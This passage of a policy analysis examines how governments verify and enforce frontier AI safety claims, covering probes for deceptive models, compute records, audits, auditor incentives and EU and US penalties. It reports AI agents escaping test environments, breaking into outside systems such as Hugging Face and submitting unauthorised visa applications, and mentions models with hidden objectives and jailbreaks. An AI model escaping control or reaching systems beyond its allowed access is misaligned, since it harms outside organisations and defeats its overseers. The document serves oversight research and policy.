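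Instead of relying on such claims, some researchers propose designing controls that keep a model from doing much harm even if it has a hidden objective, and then testing those controls. Seth and Sankarapu reply that laws often concern the model itself. This reply is weak because Article 55 and SB 53 leave developers considerable room to rely on controls. An oversight body can test controls more easily than it can rule out a hidden objective, but it must then check that the developer keeps them running.

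### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from the model's internals. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, for example to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. *Activation patching* replaces the activity in part of a model with activity from another run, to find which parts produce a behaviour. They would also compare the model before and after safety training, to see whether the training produced the pattern the probe detects.

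In one study, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. How often an alarm is correct depends on how common deception is. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, only about one alarm in eleven will be correct. Testers could use a probe like this to decide where to look, but an alarm alone would not prove a breach.

In another experiment they cite, researchers hid an objective in a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. Researchers can also use exercises like this to estimate c, since the organisers know what they hid. However, a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

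Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial of their method in which an outside verifier tries to reproduce the developer's results inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights and training data sealed. An independent body would set minimum scores beforehand, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if it failed to reproduce the results. They think this is feasible now for probes and smaller-scale patching on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters isn't yet feasible in such enclaves. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support, though doing so would be sensible whatever the result.

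### Computing records, hardware and inspections

Some claims are about how a developer built a model, and the evidence for them is in the data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what outsiders can verify now or could soon, including how much computing power a developer used, how it divided that power between training and running models, and where the chips are. The board considers checks on computing power promising because frontier models need a lot of it, large data centres are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

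A regulator could use such records to check a declaration that a model is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The total is roughly

number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training

If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach the threshold in about 29 days. A developer that ran such a cluster for two months and declared a total below the threshold would have to explain what else the chips were doing. In their open letter, The Future Society and two other groups ask for this kind of check.

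Records can be false, so the board also describes *hardware attestation*, in which equipment produces hard-to-forge evidence of what it has done. Power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering could be added to existing chips, but they measure only energy use and communication, so they can't reveal what the computation was for. Future chips might attest to the computation itself. Some recent chips already support confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator run agreed code on a private model and private test questions, so that each learns only the final result. This would let a government test a model without obtaining it or disclosing the questions, although the board doubts that the protection would withstand every state attacker.

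Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks that countries could use to verify agreements on AI. According to Seth and Sankarapu's summary, these include hardware security, site inspections, computing records, information from personnel and information-sharing. Each layer can cover a weakness in another. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and look for tampering with the meters, while an employee could reveal a second site that appears in no record. The UN board warns that developers can rent computing power in another country, which is one reason not to rely on location data alone.

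Experts disagree sharply about whether hardware checks could work between rival states. In the most optimistic estimates the board reports, reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic experts think it impossible. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can demand records and punish a company that falsifies them. In either case, these methods can show how large a training run was, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

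### When tests cause harm

Tests of AI agents can harm people who aren't involved in the tests. In 2026 some agents reached the systems of outside organisations during testing, as in the Hugging Face intrusion and the UK institute's nineteen incidents. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Officials told the company to help the affected organisations and prevent this from happening again.

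Testers can reduce the risk by cutting agents off from the internet, but this makes a test less realistic and perhaps easier for a model to recognise. A reasonable compromise is to start in isolation and allow outside connections only when testing the claim requires them, while staff watch the traffic and can stop the run. Repairing and securing the test environment is difficult to fit into a 30-day review.

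It is also unclear who should be held responsible for the damage. Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, says developers are responsible if their products hack websites. That principle is straightforward to apply when a developer runs the test itself, but less so when a government institute has asked for a version without safeguards, designed the task and connected the agent to the internet.

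## Checking claims by auditing companies

Testing a model cannot establish whether staff watch the network traffic during a test, or whether the company keeps many of the promises in its safety framework, such as who may copy the weights or who can stop a release. To check these, an oversight body needs an audit, which is an independent examination of whether a company's controls and conduct match a standard. While a model test produces new evidence about the model, an audit mostly compares evidence the company already has, including its own test results, with what the company was supposed to do. A developer can therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model if its rules allowed the release, or fail with a harmless one.

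### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer makes two promises in its framework. First, before staff use a new model widely inside the company, a safety team will test whether the model can evade monitoring, and an executive from outside the product team will approve the result. Second, nobody will access the model's weights without a colleague's permission. Early in 2029, an audit firm arrives to check the company's conduct in 2028.

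The auditors and the company first agree on the *scope*, which here is the calendar year, three models and these two promises. A badly chosen scope can make a truthful audit misleading. If it includes only the main data centre, the auditors will miss a copy of the weights in a rented one. The *criteria* are the standards the auditors measure against, in this case the framework's own wording.

To gather *evidence*, the auditors read the test reports and approvals, compare their dates with the computing logs and interview staff separately. They may also repeat a test. They could examine a random sample of the year's accesses to the weights. If 2 percent of several thousand accesses lacked permission, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 30 percent of the time (0.98^60). A sample of 150 would reduce that to about 5 percent. Software could instead compare every logged access with the permissions,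 but it would still miss any access that the system failed to log.

The *findings* compare what happened with what should have happened. For example, the auditors might find that the executive approved two models on time but approved the third eleven days after staff had started using it, because the product team was in a hurry. The auditors then form an *opinion* on the whole period, deciding whether the late approval was a small lapse or a serious failure. If the company withheld important records, they may have to decline to give an opinion.

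The remedy might be a technical block that prevents staff from accessing a new model until the approval is on file. Auditors can recommend the block and check the following year whether it works. They usually can't order it, so they depend on the company's board or a regulator to act.

### Internal, hired and appointed auditors

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so that the managers they examine don't control what the board hears. They can see more than most outsiders and can repeat an audit whenever something changes. In a 2025 analysis, Gomez and colleagues divide internal audits at a frontier developer into three levels. Model-level audits examine capability tests and safeguards, system-level audits cover areas such as access controls and incident response, and governance-level audits check who can approve a release and whether warnings reach the board.

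Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to cost the most, delay releases the most and produce the findings that go out of date fastest. They expect audits of governance to rank lowest on all three. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Someone can discover a new jailbreak overnight, while boards seldom reorganise. The paper cites an estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a yearly audit would cover about three releases, and might describe safeguards on a model the company had already replaced. They therefore recommend auditing different subjects at different intervals.

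They also see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. The company can then decide which secrets each specialist needs to see. It could have them work in a "clean room", a secure space for reviewing sensitive material, or limit how long their access lasts.

The obvious weakness of internal audit is that the company employs the auditors. A board that defers to a powerful founder may not want to hear bad news, and the public won't learn the results unless the company publishes them. Internal audit is therefore better for helping a well-meaning company find its own mistakes than for proving the company's claims to a sceptical regulator.

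An outside auditor hired by the company is more independent, but still depends on it for fees and usually for future work. A public body can reduce this dependence by choosing the auditor, and reduce it further by also controlling the auditor's pay. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models, but the American audit schemes of 2026 mostly let the developer choose the auditor.

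At the end of 2025, outside checks on frontier developers were mostly narrow. Gomez and colleagues mention dangerous-capability tests by METR, tests for deception by Apollo Research, and standard information-security certificates. They found little evidence that outside checks covered whether companies complied with their safety frameworks.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois will make that check compulsory. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. California and New York law have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

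The act's text, from the Illinois General Assembly, limits the audit to Section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, release reports and summaries of internal risk, and the ban on misleading statements. Mondaq (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the act's obligations. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15 and whistleblower protection is in Section 20, so the auditor doesn't have to check either directly. The audit may cover some of this indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow its framework. But after the incidents of 2026, an auditor ought to have an explicit duty to look for incidents that the developer never reported.

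The act gives auditors access to everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may make them read on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets and the security of the weights. However, an auditor who reaches a surprising conclusion may be unable to keep the evidence for it, which would make the audit hard for others to check later.

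The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the senior staff in charge of them;
- the methods, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may come out well after January 2028.

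The act does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. But if the report shows that the developer broke its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for that violation.

Illinois also lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits and the state's emergency agency has designated it as equivalent. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, even though the state's own audit does not.

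### California regulates the auditors

California doesn't require developers to have an audit, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a firm that audited compliance with SB 53 would have to register. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must refuse work if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct. The state can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

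Mondaq (2026) lists further rules. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations.

To register, an auditor submits its contact details, certifications, services and written procedures. This makes a bad auditor easier to trace but doesn't test competence. The rule on changing jobs also became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the digest of the final version mentions a bar only during the audit, which gives auditors who hope to join the company later a reason to be lenient.

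SB 813 offers auditors a higher, optional status. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate them as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending IVOs, for example over misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity. IVOs may charge market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. They must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require these reports to cover their findings about each company.

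A California State Assembly analysis describes a more ambitious earlier version of the law, which had a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has no commission, and its definition of a covered audit refers only to compliance with state law. The agency must still convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards.

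The law gives developers an incentive to use these standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to one of the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but thinks courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A developer could offer the audit as evidence of care if it fixed everything the auditor found, but a plaintiff might use the report against a developer that ignored the findings. This is better than giving audited companies immunity, which would have given them a strong reason to choose a lenient auditor.

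Newsom's order N-9-26 of 18 September brought the deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. For the register, Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The later date fits better with its statement that the order moved some deadlines up by about a year. The order also told the agency to work with national experts and send the Governor's office recommendations by 16 November 2026 on the feasibility and value of:

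- placing IVO staff inside frontier developers;
- having IVOs verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified;
- wider incident reporting that covers loss of control over a model.

If IVOs verified frameworks, California's system would be close to Illinois's, with the advantage that the state had vetted the auditors. Placing staff inside a developer would keep findings from going out of date, because a resident evaluator could notice a skipped test the same week. But evaluators who sit beside the engineers every day also depend on their goodwill, so the state would probably need to rotate the evaluators and let them report to it directly.

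### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq, the companies commit to four layers of control. They will monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the reports.

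This is ordinary corporate risk management, and it combines internal and external audit sensibly. But the Accord doesn't define independence, set out what auditors must test or require anyone to publish a report, so a company could claim to have kept its promise after a week's review by a friendly consultant. The Accord also names no agency to supervise compliance and has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

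| Scheme | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Conditions for auditors | Who receives the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large developers | Developer | Relevant expertise, no financial interest in the client, fee independent of the result | Public and state, with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | No | Audited company | Registration from 2029, limits on conflicts of interest | Audited company |
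| California SB 813 | No | Audited company | Optional state designation | No duty to publish |
| California order N-9-26 | Asks experts about IVO checks | Not settled | Earlier deadlines for the two laws | Not settled |
| White House Accord | No, a voluntary promise | Developer | Independence, undefined | Committee of the board |

### How much an audit should promise

None of these schemes grades audits by how thorough they are. Readers who see that two companies passed may not realise that one auditor spent a week with documents and the other spent months with staff and logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for grading thoroughness. Brundage founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of frontier developers.

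The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, while AAL-4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The scale is useful because it separates how good the result was from how thoroughly the auditor checked. A company could have an excellent result at AAL-1, but a government deciding whether to trust it with something important could reasonably ask for a higher level. Illinois could require auditors to name the level in their reports without changing its basic system. The highest level is still more an aim than an available service, because auditors would need ways to detect records that a developer had falsified or hidden.

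### When the client pays

In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to "let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the problem to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

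Factories in India provide unusually good evidence on this problem. The state of Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial there with 473 plants. The trial put 233 of them under a reformed system and left the rest under the old rules.

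In the reformed system, plants no longer chose their auditor. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully in the reformed one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants in the reformed system then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average,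 mainly because of cuts by the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A simple calculation helps to explain why the combination might work. Let F be the value of a client's future business, q the extra chance of losing it after a bad report, b the chance that someone catches a false report, and P the penalty for it. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

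b × P > q × F

Suppose a developer's future business is worth $5 million to an auditor, and an unfavorable report adds 40 percentage points to the chance of losing it. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $2 million on average. If checks catch one false report in ten, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $20 million to outweigh that loss. Assigning auditors at random brings the added chance of losing business close to zero, and repeating measurements raises the chance of catching a false report.

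Illinois does neither. Its act bars payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer can still choose another auditor the next year. The act does not provide for routine repeat checks, and its civil penalties apply to developers, not auditors. California can impose a serious penalty by striking an auditor off the register for a false report, but only if someone discovers that the report is false.

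Gujarat's reform would be harder to copy for frontier AI. There are only a handful of large developers, so an auditor may depend heavily on each. An auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. Few firms have the expertise to do the audits, so a developer could often guess whom the state would send, and after a few years the same people would come back. Compliance is also harder to measure. An engineer can check a factory's emissions by putting another probe in the same chimney, but no instrument shows whether an AI company "substantially complied".

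On the other hand, a small market makes it cheaper to repeat checks. With perhaps ten audits a year, a state could pay a second team to redo part of each one. That team should concentrate on questions with a right answer, such as when an approval was given or how many people opened the weights. The 80 percent figure is unlikely to hold exactly for AI companies, but their auditors would probably also become more honest if the companies stopped choosing and paying them.

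Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, so the legislature could collect audit fees in the same way. Pooling would achieve much less if each developer could still pick its auditor. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and suggesting that companies give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. A company would find it harder to punish one honest group if others were likely to report the same thing.

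People also disagree about whether audits should be compulsory. Bauer-Kahan worries that without a requirement, companies will test their models only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replies that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Both have a point, but how auditors are chosen and paid may matter more than the legal duty. The Gujarat audits were compulsory in both groups, yet they were nearly worthless under one set of incentives and useful under the other.

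### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026; first published as a preprint in 2019) proposes giving private firms a much larger role. The government would choose an outcome, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars, and license private firms that show they can achieve it. The companies that make the cars would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would write the detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations. The government would audit the private regulators.

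Regulatory markets are meant to solve two problems. Legislatures are poor at turning broad aims into technical requirements, and industry committees have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Elected governments would instead make the value judgments, and private regulators would compete to find good methods. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce new tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also operate in many countries by obtaining a licence in each.

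SB 813 is similar in that the state recognises private experts, but an IVO can't make rules or punish anyone, and developers don't have to hire one. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer if governments applied the idea to frontier models.

A common objection is that private regulators will compete by being lenient, because developers would prefer whichever one approved their models fastest and strict regulators would lose clients. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government guard against this by licensing the regulators and judging them by their results. That could work well for bank fraud or car accidents, where there are enough cases to compare, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year under a strict regulator and a 3 percent chance under a lenient one. If each regulator oversees five developers for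 two years, the strict one has a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 74 percent chance, so the government would probably see no difference between them.

The government would have to use other measures, such as how often covert testers get past the safeguards of each private regulator's client companies. The US Government Accountability Office has shown that a public body can run such tests. But private regulators would then have a reason to focus on whatever the government measured, and might neglect risks inside the companies that no customer could test for.

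Customers and investors might also reward strict regulation, but only if they can recognise it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for quality. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and the paper argues for independent certification, but the gap is large enough to suggest that investors wouldn't notice a lenient regulator by themselves.

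The Gujarat reform suggests a more direct solution, in which the government assigns each developer its private regulator. That would largely stop regulators from attracting clients by being lenient. It would also remove much of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve regulation, unless the government gave more work to the regulators that performed best. To do that, the government would need a good way to measure their performance before anything went badly wrong.

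## Corrective orders and fines

In the EU, once auditors or testers have found a breach, the Commission can fine the developer or order it to correct the breach, subject to court review. In US states, an attorney general generally has to persuade a judge to do so.

Suppose the AI Office evaluates a model and finds that a well-known jailbreak gets it to help users attack a power grid. The Commission will want the developer to fix the safeguards and may also want to punish the developer for releasing the model in that condition. The AI Act has a separate procedure for each.

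### From dialogue to an order

The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. In this case, the developer might promise to block the jailbreak within two weeks and let outside testers check the fix. That would probably be quicker than a contested case.

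The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers evaluations and fines, lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision to close was based on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The regulation has applied since 10 August 2026.

The Commission can also act without the developer's agreement. Article 93 allows it to "request" three kinds of measure:

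- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, training summaries and the appointment of an EU representative, among other things;
- steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

These requests are orders in all but name, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them.

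The first item on the list oddly omits Article 55, which contains the most important duties for frontier models, including those on cybersecurity and systemic risk. On a plain reading, the Commission can order a developer to publish a missing training summary simply because it is missing. But it would have to evaluate the model and find a serious systemic risk before it could order better security. That is awkward when the weakness is in the company's test environment rather than the model. The Commission could still fine the developer for breaching Article 55, and the threat of a fine might get the problem fixed.

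Developers also have procedural rights at this stage. *Article 94*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives them the same rights that Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation gives companies selling other products. An authority must state the exact grounds for an order and explain how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing the order, unless the matter is too urgent.

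The implementing act lets the Commission order interim measures in an emergency, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs evidence that appears, on first examination, to show an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. In the power-grid example, the Commission could order the developer to block the jailbreak immediately and decide later whether to impose a fine.

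### How the Commission imposes a fine

The Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches the act, fails to answer an information request properly, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be 30 percent of turnover, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

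The fine for refusing access is more useful because the implementing act adds details missing from Article 92. Under the act, the Commission may ask for a model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. A developer could still dispute whether the Commission needed the weights, but it could no longer argue that the rules don't mention them.

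The act sets a higher maximum fine for breaching its bans than for failing to secure a model that can attack a power grid. A company that offers an app for generating non-consensual nude images can be fined up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file except the authorities' internal documents, but may not share it with the developer. This lets them challenge evidence from a rival without revealing the rival's secrets to their client.

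The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. An information request or another investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

The Commission's power to impose daily penalties is less clear. Both Article 101 and the implementing act mention "periodic penalty payments", which usually means a sum that grows until a company complies. But the sentence in Article 101 that grants the Commission its power mentions only fines, and neither text sets a daily rate. A developer that defied an order might therefore face only a single fine, unless the Commission started another case.

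### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any order, binding commitments or fine concerning a general-purpose model. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this. In these reports, and in a similar one from Punto Informatico, "investigating" probably meant gathering information.

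A fine for the Hugging Face intrusion would be difficult to defend. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August. The developer's duties had applied for a year by then, but OpenAI could argue that a fine would punish it retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case over later incidents, or over safeguards that were still inadequate after 2 August. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the Commission can't enforce the rules until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

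The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms, suggests how long an AI case could take. InSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that since April 2023 the Commission has opened more than a dozen proceedings and issued preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases. It has fined three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million).

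In December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in an investigation that began in 2024, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Meta rejects the findings and can still contest them. At that pace, an AI case opened in early 2027 would reach preliminary findings around 2029, when the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

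### American penalties

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has civil penalties for developers. None of these penalties rises with the size of the company.

California's case against OpenAI relies mainly on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August 2026. He served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role.

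The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the public. It doesn't cite SB 53, perhaps because the intrusion may fall outside that law's narrow definitions. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 too if any of those policies were in the framework OpenAI published under that law.

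Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The complaint also claims that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Bonta, the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesman says that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

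California is asking for $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*), but the other remedies may matter more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could regulate the test environment directly, which the Commission would find hard to do under Article 93.

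At the federal level, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, confirmed to Reuters in September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order against the company, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would go further. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty gives a company good reason to correct a continuing failure, such as a missing document, but is much weaker against a short event. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about two and a half days, so if a court counted it as one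 violation over three days, the maximum penalty would be $750,000.

The bill's prospects improved somewhat in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. But Schatz and Warner, both Democrats, would have to reintroduce their bill, because it lapses when the old Congress ends in early January 2027. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump, who chose a voluntary accord with the companies in September, could veto this one. New hearings are likely, but a federal penalty before Trump's term ends in January 2029 would probably need his support.

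### When a fine deters

If a developer cares only about money, a penalty deters it from a breach when

p × F > G

F is the penalty, G is what the breach is worth to the developer, and p is the chance that the developer will have to pay the penalty.

A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could earn an extra $90 million by skipping a month of safety tests. The maximum European fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million for this developer, which would deter the breach if the probability of punishment were above 15 percent. A $1 million penalty would not deter it even if punishment were certain, because the developer would still be $89 million better off.

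| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Share of a $20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3 percent |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005 percent |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005 percent, then 0.015 percent |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 0.0000125 percent |
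| Schatz-Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | 0.00125 percent per day |

The comparison overstates the deterrent effect of the European fine, because authorities seldom impose the maximum. If the developer expected a tenth of it, or $60 million, even certain punishment would not outweigh a gain of $90 million. Delay also weakens the fine. For a company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, $600 million payable in three years is equivalent to about $450 million today, so p would have to exceed 20 percent.

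The American figures may understate the possible fines, because a court can count many violations. If a judge treated each of a million customers who read a misleading safety claim as a separate violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. If the judge instead counted each misleading statement once, the fine might be a few thousand dollars. Because F is so uncertain, the law may deter cautious companies much more than bold ones.

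Making a developer surrender its profits also helps, but only if the developer is likely to be caught. With that remedy, the condition becomes p × (G + F) > G, where p is the probability of being caught, G is the gain and F is the penalty. For a gain of $90 million and a penalty of $1 million, p would have to be about 99 percent.

Many failures also don't begin with a decision to break the law. When OpenAI decided how closely to watch its tests, it wasn't choosing to attack Hugging Face. A developer deciding how much to spend on a precaution has to consider how much it reduces the chance of a fine. If better monitoring would lower the chance of a $600 million fine from 30 percent to 10 percent, a developer should be willing to spend up to $120 million on it. If the fine were $1 million, the same reduction would justify spending only $200,000.

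### What the calculation leaves out

Publicity about a breach can harm a developer beyond the fine. A hospital may hesitate to buy from a developer whose agents have broken into other companies, and investors may ask for better terms. This can make a small penalty more effective than the formula implies, particularly for a company that sells to cautious businesses.

Victims and governments can also sue an AI company over harm. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused to users, according to the Associated Press. Damages can be much larger than a statutory penalty, but plaintiffs usually have to prove that the company caused the harm.

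Some companies would take precautions without the threat of penalties, because their managers don't want to hurt people. But an executive who decides to skip a test may get a bonus for the early launch and leave before the company pays a fine.

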